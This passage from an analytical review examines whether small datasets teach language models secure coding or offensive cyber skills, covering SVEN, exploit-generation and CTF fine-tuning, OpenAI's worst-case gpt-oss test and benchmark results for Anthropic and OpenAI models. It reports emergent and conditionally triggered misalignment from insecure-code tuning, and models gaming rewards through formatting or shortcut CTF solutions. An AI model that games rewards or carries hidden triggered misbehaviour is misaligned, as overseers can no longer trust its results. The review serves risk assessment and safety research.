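| Weakness types tested | Original model | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 types in the training data | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| 4 other types | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
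| 13 further types | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

The secure prefix helped on types missing from the training data, but its benefit fell from 33 points to 24 and then to 8. The set of 13 is probably the better guide to unfamiliar weaknesses, because one of the four other types, CWE-119, is the general category for memory buffer errors such as out-of-bounds reads and writes, which were already in the training data. Some tasks also got worse, including one involving file permissions, where the share of secure programs fell by almost 20 points.

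These results look more like elicitation than teaching. The original CodeGen already wrote secure code more than half the time, so such a small prefix mainly needs to make it do so more often. He and Vechev make a similar argument to explain why their method needs so little data.

### What later tests changed

He and Vechev used a separate set of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval, to test whether the code worked. The secure prefix lowered CodeGen's first-attempt success on these problems slightly, from 14.0 to 11.7 percent. This is weak evidence that the programs that passed the security check also worked, because a program that does nothing useful can easily be free of vulnerabilities. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) trains on SVEN's 803 pairs but tests the same output for both security and correctness, which has become a common standard.

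*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter test to SVEN and to SafeCoder, a later method that tunes the model itself with LoRA on 465 security examples mixed with general instructions. On Python tasks, CodeQL rated about 65 percent of each method's expected outputs secure, but only 5.8 percent of SVEN's and 3.0 percent of SafeCoder's were both secure and working when checked with unit tests.

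Those last two figures are doubtful. When Tessa and colleagues required code to pass the unit tests and every other check, the rates rose to 7.0 and 10.2 percent, which is impossible if the rule works as they describe. They also left the untuned backbones out of this comparison, so some of the failures may reflect weak models.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) supplies the missing control for SafeCoder by comparing it with the untuned model. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests function and security together, the untuned CodeLlama-7B wrote working code 40.5 percent of the time. After SafeCoder tuning, it did so only 8.8 percent of the time, a loss that has to be weighed against any improvement in security. In the audit by Tessa and colleagues, the SafeCoder model still solved 35.9 percent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, so an ordinary coding test would have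 shown little sign of this loss.

Newer methods avoid some of the damage but improve security only modestly on unfamiliar weaknesses. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) changes a model's weights directly and aims to preserve working code. On weakness types not used for the edits, its method raised the share of secure code from 49.3 to 54.8 percent in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and from 53.6 to 54.3 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) used an easier test, new programming tasks with familiar weakness types. The benefits of tuning carried over unevenly to the three tasks tested.

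Asking a model for secure code has become a serious alternative to tuning it. In 2023, a comment stating that the following code was secure had no effect on CodeGen. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that an explicit request for secure code makes current models without secure-code tuning write more secure programs, with little change in how often the programs work. Much of the difference is probably because current models are also trained to follow instructions, whereas CodeGen had learned only to continue text. The newer result also strengthens the case that secure-code tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows.

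A model that is good at judging code can help another model write it. *SecCodePRM* (2026) trains a model to score code for security while another model writes it. On CWEval, using these scores to help select programs raised the share that were both working and secure by about 13 percent over the baseline. The system therefore benefited from a defensive skill that its code-writing model had not learned.

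### One dataset for both directions

SVEN learned two prefixes in a single training run from the same pairs of secure and vulnerable functions. One prefix makes the model more likely to write secure code and the other makes it more likely to write vulnerable code, and the user can keep either one. Public datasets built to train detectors often contain the same kind of pairs, so calling a dataset defensive describes its intended use more than what a model could learn from it.

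However, the secure prefix moved the model further than the vulnerable one in every row of the table, although the original model had more room to get worse than to improve in the first two rows and almost as much in the third. He and Vechev warn that someone could distribute an altered open model or run a malicious code-completion service, and that users might not notice because the code would still work. That danger is real, but the attacker would need control over the model that people use. Writing vulnerable code is also a limited offensive skill. It is much easier than finding and exploiting a flaw in someone else's program, and the original CodeGen already did it about 41 percent of the time.

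Tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who called this emergent misalignment, found that GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice after they trained it to write vulnerable code without warning the user. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93 percent of the insecure-coding task, so the task and the change in behavior are at least partly separable. The change can also go unnoticed in ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley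 and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on harmless conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 20 percent of the data. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. These experiments measure what a model is inclined to do, and a model can become more hostile without getting better at finding, repairing or exploiting vulnerabilities.

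## Can a small dataset teach a model to write exploits?

Several research groups have gone further than SVEN by training models directly on offensive material, using datasets of a few hundred to about ten thousand examples. Scores usually rose, but part of the increase came from better presentation or tool use.

### Drafting exploits from CVE records

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on drafting proofs of concept for known vulnerabilities. The team, at Cisco, asked for code that would demonstrate an attack, not just an input that causes a crash. Some prompts contained only the CVE description, while others added database entries, security advisories and related material from GitHub. All the models did better with more information, and the entry from the US National Vulnerability Database helped a great deal.

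GPT-5.2 compared each draft with a public reference exploit and scored it on eight criteria, for a maximum of 26 points. The researchers did not run the drafts. The test covered 46 CVEs that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (remote code execution) and 22 that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder (path traversal). On remote code execution, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 16.96 points. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 6.58.

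Chen, Li and colleagues then tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on exploits for just over 4,500 other CVEs, covering 126 weakness types. Its score on remote code execution rose to 9.38, an increase of more than 42.5 percent. That put it ahead of GPT-4o (7.09) but behind the untuned Qwen3-30B (10.44). The gain was uneven across the criteria:

| Criterion | Maximum | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the right flaw precisely | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
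| Works reliably and repeatably | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| Avoids harmful side effects | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 |
| Verifies its own success | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| Follows a clear strategy | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Guards against unintended use | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Implementation quality | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The largest gain was in avoiding harmful side effects. Targeting, probably the best guide to whether a draft attacks the right flaw, rose by 0.26 points out of 5. Documentation rose slightly more, although its maximum is only 1. The tuned model therefore wrote safer and better-documented drafts that were only a little more accurate.

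Tuning lowered the path traversal score from 13.53 to 10.18. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that these attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorise, while remote code execution requires longer chains of reasoning. This could explain why the untuned model did so much better on path traversal, but not directly why tuning made it worse. A shortage of examples seems unlikely to be the cause, because path traversal was the third most common weakness type in the training data. Tuning may have pushed the model to answer every vulnerability in the same style, since its scores on the two groups were 7 points apart before tuning and less than 1 point apart afterwards.

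The average of the two results, weighted by the number of test CVEs, rises from about 8.8 points before tuning to 9.6 after, an increase of roughly 9 percent. The 42.5 percent figure applies only to remote code execution and comes from the best of many training configurations. If the researchers chose that configuration using the same test CVEs, that choice would favour the tuned model.

### Judged exploits and executed exploits

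Whether an exploit works can depend on one exact detail, such as a software version or the order of two steps. A draft that gets that detail wrong can look almost identical to a working one, so a judge that only reads the code may miss the error. The judge could also mark down a working exploit for taking a different approach from the reference. Reading alone can mislead even experts, as the Anthropic researchers found with the FreeBSD flaw.

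Another problem is that the scoring system gives seven of its 26 points for avoiding side effects, guarding against unintended use and providing documentation, so a harmless, well-documented draft can score points without working. The eight criteria describe a draft in more detail than a single pass or fail would, but their total doesn't show whether the exploit works.

Some of the scores also seem to be poor measures of skill. GPT-5 scored 4.10, well below the untuned Qwen3-8B. In early tests, GPT-5 had refused more than 82 percent of requests for exploits. The published scores exclude rejected answers, but partial refusals or formatting problems still seem a likelier explanation for its low score than a lack of ability. GPT-5.2 came second in a ranking that it also judged. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can be biased and inconsistent, and recommend that future studies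 rely mainly on running the exploits.

CyberGym is a benchmark of more than a thousand vulnerability-reproduction tasks. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the agent receives a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. It gets no credit for an explanation alone.

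Running an exploit can also give a wrong verdict. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent language model, notes that an incomplete patch can cause the test to reject a correct input, and that unrelated changes between the two versions can alter the result. But these problems affect particular programs, and researchers can investigate them by rerunning those programs. A judge's error can be much harder to notice if nobody runs the exploit.

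### Training on capture-the-flag runs

Capture-the-flag exercises make success easy to check because the solver has to obtain a hidden string. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set up 658 public exercises in isolated containers for agents to attempt. They collected 486 records of successful attempts by larger models and tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on them. Each record contained the agent's reasoning, its commands and the computer's responses.

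The same team had already tried training without real exercises. For *Cyber-Zero* (2025), they used 9,464 simulated attempts, in which a language model imitated the computer's responses. In both projects, they excluded material that overlapped with three test benchmarks. The table gives the share of exercises that the 32-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt:

| Benchmark | Exercises | Untuned | After 486 real runs | After 9,464 simulated runs |
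|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All three | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Training on the 486 real runs raised the number of exercises the model solved from 71 to 103, and half of the additional 32 were at high-school level. On Cybench, the model solved 7 exercises, up from 2. Real runs also added 5.6 points to the scores of both smaller models, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters, while simulated runs added 9.9 and 9.0 points respectively.

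These gains are transfer to exercises the models had not trained on, but the tests used the same kind of task and nearly the same agent software as the training. The tests do not measure how well the models would attack real programs, where there is no hidden string to find and a solution may not exist.

Performance rose fairly steadily as the team added real runs, except for one small dip in the 14-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that the data taught the models something, but they could have been learning to exploit flaws, to operate the agent software, or both.

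Another result in *Cyber-Zero* suggests that being able to operate the agent software matters a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had tuned as a software-engineering agent solved none of the exercises at first, then 16.7 percent after training on simulated runs. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size rose from 10.8 to 16.8 percent. Since the two models ended up almost level, much of the first model's larger gain probably came from overcoming a problem with the agent software. But its initial failure also means that practice as an agent does not automatically improve CTF performance. The simulated runs may have helped because of their security content, because they matched the format of the test, or both.

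Attackers can also raise CTF scores without this kind of data. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports large gains on InterCode-CTF from little compute. Repeatedly refining the prompt looked most effective, and allowing more attempts or more steps per attempt also helped. A fair test of what the model learned from the 486 runs would give the untuned model the same advantages.

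The hidden string also doesn't show how an agent found it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that CTF-Dojo accepted training runs because they ended in the right string and didn't check how the agents got it. Some runs could therefore have taught shortcuts. *CTFusion* (2026) raises a related concern that when tests reuse old exercises, models may have seen the solutions in pretraining or may be able to look them up. The untuned models had the same pretraining, so this contamination doesn't fully explain why the tuned models did better, but tuning could have made them better at using solutions seen in pretraining.

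### Reinforcement learning on cryptography challenges

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) let Llama 3.1 8B attempt challenges and rewarded its successes, rather than training it to imitate successful runs. They used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, and generated 5,000 training challenges automatically. The model could run Python code. Training covered only the easy challenges, because on harder ones the model rarely found the answer and learned to collect the small rewards for correct formatting instead.

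The researchers allowed eight attempts per challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model trained without hints solved 88 percent of new challenges of the same kind. The paper gives two starting scores, 35 percent in the introduction and 10 percent in the results. The 10 percent matches the untuned model's score on challenges of all difficulties, but the 88 percent is for easy ones, so 35 percent is probably the fairer baseline. From either baseline, the model became much better at the type of task it had practised.

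Transfer to other tasks was weaker and depended on the training method:

| Training | picoCTF, solved | Change in points | Cryptography quiz, correct | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 8% | +1 | 3% | −1 |
| With hints | 18% | +11 | 4% | 0 |
| Hints first, then none | 18% | +11 | 19% | +15 |

picoCTF contains 120 exercises from several areas of security, but 95 of them include files that the agent could not process efficiently. The quiz has 135 multiple-choice questions with four to eight options each. For a question with one correct option, eight random guesses would include the right answer between 66 and 90 percent of the time. Scores of 3 to 19 percent suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer, so the 15-point gain says little about how much cryptography the model learned.

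The training curves show that the model picked up practical habits early. It learned the required answer format within about 50 steps, and most of its improvement in writing code that ran without errors came in the first 30. The share of training attempts that solved the challenge rose more slowly, from 10 to 30 percent over the whole run of about 250 steps. This slower rise is better evidence of new skill, although better use of Python could explain some of it. Access to Python raised o3's score on the test challenges from 32 to 92 percent without any extra training.

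### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, their own collection of training tasks and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. The researchers trained the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

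The cyber training used 264 CTF challenges at high-school and university level, along with some of unspecified difficulty. The researchers used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks that required a sequence of attack steps. No model completed any of them without hints.

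Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful runs, sampling it repeatedly, and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None of these added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but hundreds of failures against a live system would be hard to hide.

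Removing refusals had improved gpt-oss's biology scores in the same study, but the model already answered all the cyber test questions. Web access added little, because the model did not try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4 percent. Most of the failures the researchers observed were general ones, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. The researchers were not surprised that 264 more exercises made little difference, because gpt-oss already had extensive training as an agent.

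This could also explain why CTF-Dojo achieved so much more with a similarly small dataset. Its Qwen3 models may have had more to learn about working as agents, so a few hundred examples could correct basic mistakes. But the studies also used different tests. CTF-Dojo's largest gain was on high-school exercises, while Wallace and colleagues could not use their easier challenges to measure improvement because the model had trained on them.

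OpenAI's result is good evidence that this training set added little to this model, but weaker evidence about the most an attacker could achieve. The researchers acknowledge that their data was limited and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate agent software might have helped. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since the study contributed to its decision to release the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model did not reach the "High" level of cyber capability, at which OpenAI expects a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm.

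No public study from 2026 seems to repeat the experiment on a newer open-weight model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a reported pre-release study of this kind, although parts of their review appear to date from 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls such tests a necessary step before an open-weight release.

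Developers can also now train on much more realistic material. *MiMo-V2.6* describes reinforcement learning on reproducing real vulnerabilities, drawn from a public source with tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The model's developers describe this skill as a foundation for exploit development. OpenAI used only 264 exercises, so its result is weak evidence about what training at this scale would add.

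### Does offensive training improve defence?

None of the main experiments in these offensive studies measured detection or repair. The CTF-Dojo and *Cyber-Zero* teams tested their models on more CTFs, and Muzsai and colleagues added only the quiz. OpenAI's cyber tests consisted of CTFs and simulated networks. Chen, Li and colleagues expect some transfer to patching and the discovery of new flaws, but leave both to future work. Many CTF exercises require finding a flaw before exploiting it, but that is a different task from reliably judging whether ordinary code, most of which is safe, has a flaw.

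*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model on successful repair runs and tested them only on repair, not on writing exploits. With the stronger of two teachers, the largest model's success rate rose from 58.0 to 72.7 percent. It also improved on programs in three languages missing from the training data, but only by about two points.

Lbath and colleagues examined how the models improved by separating how often a model tests its repair from how often the repair succeeds:

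success rate = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₂

Here c is the share of tasks on which the model runs a check during or after an edit, q₁ is the success rate on those tasks, and q₂ is the success rate on the rest. For the 12-billion-parameter model, c rose from 20.7 to 82.7 percent while q₁ barely changed, so the gain came from learning to check its work. The 31-billion-parameter model already ran checks on 92.7 percent of tasks, and most of its improvement came from a 10-point rise in q₁.

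The amount of data also mattered. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 8.7 percent before tuning, 3.6 percent after training on 220 runs and 16.0 percent after training on 880. A very small dataset can therefore disrupt a model's existing behavior without being large enough to teach it a better approach. The habit of trying something, checking the result and revising it would also be useful for writing exploits, but Lbath and colleagues did not test whether their models had improved at writing them.

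## Does offensive skill grow when developers do not train for it?

OpenAI's extra security exercises added little to gpt-oss's offensive skill. Anthropic says models get better at writing exploits as a by-product of getting better at code, reasoning and long tasks. If that is right, controlling small offensive datasets would do little to limit offensive skill.

### The by-product thesis

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote of its offensive security skills, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

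Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned the flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a test on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 reached the third of Anthropic's five severity levels once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten programs.

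Anthropic's account of a typical run shows how ordinary programming skill could lead to exploits. The model read source code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and added debugging code when it needed more information, much as a programmer does when tracking down a crash. The results did not depend on expert prompting, since the main instruction was just to find a vulnerability. Anthropic engineers with no security training left the model working overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

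The claim is narrower than it sounds, because a developer can leave exploit writing out of its goals and still include security problems among the thousands of coding tasks it uses after pretraining. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) proposes roughly this explanation. Its author suspects that explicit reinforcement learning, rather than a research breakthrough or larger-scale pretraining, was the main cause of the jump. The original claim depends heavily on facts about training that Anthropic has not published.

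### Cyber skill and software skill over time

If offensive skill comes from general progress, it should rise at about the same rate as skill at ordinary software work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how fast offensive skill is rising. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model completes it 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest.

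The institute then fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated it at 8 months, which means horizons grow almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using results published by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering.

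The by-product thesis predicts these similar rates, but they would also appear if developers had been adding more security tasks to training along with more coding tasks. The match is also not very precise, because AISI's estimate nearly halved in three months, and leaving out any single model moves the February figure to between 4.1 and 5.0.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend. Its test was nearly too easy for them, with only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process per task.

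Near-perfect scores like these can hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But on ExploitBench, which divides progress towards a full exploit into 16 steps, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.90 steps and GPT-5.5 completed 4.44. Anthropic ran that comparison with the benchmark's standard agent software, so GPT-5.5 might have done better with OpenAI's own.

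AISI also tested an earlier and a later version of Mythos Preview. The later version completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. Some of the model's offensive skill may therefore have come from late training, but AISI's result doesn't show whether that was ordinary agent training or training on security tasks.

### Models trained for defence

Two developers have trained models on security skills usually classed as defensive. Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In its post *Building AI for cyber defenders*, the company said it had worked on finding and patching vulnerabilities and had deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Sonnet 4.5 still scored much higher on the Cybench CTFs than Sonnet 3.7, released seven months earlier. With ten attempts per exercise,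 it solved 76.5 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for Sonnet 3.7.

Leaving out exploit training did not prevent a high CTF score. It is unknown whether the defensive training raised the score, because the two models differ in many other ways and Anthropic published no comparison with a version of Sonnet 4.5 that lacked the defensive training.

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, as the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares it with the previous Codex model on offensive tests, some of them run by Irregular, an outside security company:

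| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | – | No material change |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks, scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The score for vulnerability research and exploitation fell slightly, though it should have been among the first to rise if training to find vulnerabilities had carried over strongly to offence. The gains came in long attacks across a network, where a model has to keep track of a plan and recover from failures. OpenAI points to better autonomy over long tasks. This fits the by-product thesis better than it fits direct transfer from finding flaws.

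The evidence is still limited. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is older than both models in the table, passed nine scenarios. Irregular also used different agent software for the new model than for the old one. In Irregular's tests, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex on network attacks and vulnerability research.

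OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, the level gpt-oss had not reached in the worst-case test. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could no longer rule it out.

### Claude Opus 5 and the Mythos models

Anthropic's mid-2026 models allow a more informative comparison, because the company made a stronger statement about one of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026), "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks." This describes the training material, whereas the statement about Mythos Preview described only what Anthropic had set out to do. Anthropic compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, a more capable model from June.

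Five benchmarks cover different parts of an attack:

| Benchmark | Starting material | Task |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 entry points into 228 fully patched open-source projects | Find an unknown memory flaw and develop it as far as possible |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, in 50 categories | Write an exploit that reads and copies a secret |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with their patches | Progress through 16 steps towards running any code |
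| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | Run unauthorised code and read a secret |
| CyScenarioBench | Simulated company networks | Plan and carry out an attack in several stages |

Only OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built from programs covered by Google's testing service of the same name, requires the model to find a flaw itself. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for these tests, so blocked requests did not lower the scores. The figures for Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, released in September.

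| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 12.61 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | Not reported |

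The first row has two figures for Opus 4.8 because Anthropic reported two different success rates. The Mythos 5 card lists 61.5 percent, and the Opus 5 card, published a month later, lists 38.5 percent. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so one of them is probably the share of targets on which the model failed.

The higher figure, 61.5 percent, is more likely to be Opus 4.8's success rate. According to the Mythos 5 card, Opus 4.8 went beyond a basic crash and gained the ability to write to memory on 18.2 percent of targets. If it had crashed only 38.5 percent of targets, it would have gained that ability in 47 percent of its crashes, compared with 41 percent for Mythos 5. That would be surprising, because Opus 4.8 is much weaker on every other exploitation test. If it crashed 61.5 percent, the share falls to 30 percent, which is more plausible. The improvement in discovery from Opus 4.8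 to Opus 5 would then be 18 points rather than 41.

### Starting an exploit and finishing it

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but clearly weaker at exploiting them. The Firefox results show where the models separate. A trial earns partial credit if the model gains control of a register, one of the small stores inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. It earns full credit if the exploit works. The overall rate is therefore a product of two others:

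full exploits = share of trials with at least partial success × share of those that the model completes

| Model | At least partial success | Completed, of those | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 of 250 (68.8%) | 22 of 172 (12.8%) | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 218 of 250 (87.2%) | 131 of 218 (60.1%) | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 of 250 (90.0%) | 221 of 225 (98.2%) | 88.4% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 got started on exploits about equally often, but Opus 5 failed to finish two in five, while Mythos 5 almost never failed. One possible explanation, though perhaps too simple, is that general progress improves a model's ability to find flaws, while finishing an exploit takes special training.

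The first two rows count against that conclusion. Opus 5 produced six times as many full exploits as Opus 4.8, but only 1.3 times as many partial successes. Its completion rate was 4.7 times as high, so most of the improvement was in finishing exploits. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks. The pattern is the same on ExploitBench, where full exploits rose from 2 to 99. These results, which concern the skill that worries people most, are the strongest evidence for the by-product thesis.

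The partial Firefox score measures the start of exploitation, though Anthropic treats it as a measure of finding vulnerabilities. The test supplies the crashes, so a model that gains control of a register has already begun to exploit a flaw that another model found.

The 250 trials also contain fewer than 250 separate problems. Each trial names one crash category as a starting point, but the model can look through all the crashes and choose the most useful. A model that recognises one especially exploitable flaw could therefore succeed from many starting points, which might explain part of the jump from 60 to 98 percent. The test also runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without its usual sandbox, so even an exploit that earns a full score is far from taking over a user's browser.

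ExploitGym provides a little more evidence. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved substantially on Opus 4.8 and came close to Mythos 5 when each model had two hours per target. Anthropic had each model judge whether its own attempts used the intended flaw, so small differences between models are hard to trust.

### Attacks on whole networks

Opus 5 roughly matched the Mythos models on AISI's simulated networks. In these "cyber ranges", a model starts with a foothold in a network and must work its way through to a goal. Opus 5 completed the first range, a 32-step attack on a company, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each completed it in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

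A second range has some basic defences, and no model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Only Mythos Preview has completed the industrial control range, where Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5.

The ranges contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, so a model can make progress by linking known weaknesses. It has less need to turn a difficult memory flaw into a working exploit, which is where Opus 5 fell behind. This could explain why the models look equal on the ranges but not on Firefox.

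CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, because it also rewards planning over many stages, yet Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 13 points. Irregular, which developed the benchmark, includes defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker, while on AISI's ranges nobody acts on the alarms. But Anthropic used only nine of the challenges, and a lead of that size could come from two or three of them. Less than six months before Opus 5, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the challenges that Irregular gave it, so this skill has also grown quickly.

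### Do the models find flaws equally well?

Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 look tied on OSS-Fuzz. Their scores span only 1.3 points, and with about 830 targets, chance alone would move each score by about a point. Mythos Preview scored a little lower, at 76.7 percent.

But four models that differ in other respects might also all score near 80 percent because that is close to the maximum possible score. The programs are fully patched, and some may contain no flaw that a model could reach. If a fifth of the targets have no such flaw, 80 percent is the maximum. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 in every exploitation result in the table but scored slightly lower on this test, as one would expect if both models were near the maximum.

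The test also gives a model the same credit for an obvious crash as for a subtle one that experts have missed for years. The data suggest that Opus 5 finds some flaw about as often as Mythos 5, but it could still miss more of the difficult ones.

The best models have also nearly saturated CyberGym, the benchmark for reproducing known flaws, so Anthropic dropped it from the Opus 5 card. Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent on it and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, even though their results on Firefox exploits differed tenfold.

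The counts of complete exploits are very small. If the two models were equally good, a gap as large as 4 to 13 would arise by chance about one time in 20, and 13 to 17 is very weak evidence of a difference. The claim that Mythos 5 is better at exploitation rests mostly on the Firefox results, with some support from ExploitBench.

### Did Mythos 5 have cyber-specific training?

If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on security tasks, its lead over Opus 5 would be a rough estimate of what such training adds. Anthropic has not made clear whether it did, and the cyber section of the Mythos 5 card describes the model's results and safeguards but not how it acquired the skill.

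The Mythos 5.1 card is no more help. In its summary of the training data, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then says it trained the model to be a good assistant. The summary for Opus 5 is almost identical, even though Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks and makes no such statement about Mythos 5 or 5.1. The omission may be significant, or the company may simply not have repeated the statement.

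Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for cyber skills, yet the model was better than Opus 5 at finishing exploits. It produced full Firefox exploits in 70.8 percent of trials, against 52.4 percent for Opus 5, and 12 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, against 4. The two were almost level on ExploitBench, at 9.90 steps for Mythos Preview and 10.14 for Opus 5. If Anthropic's account is accurate, cyber-specific training does not explain most of the Mythos models' lead.

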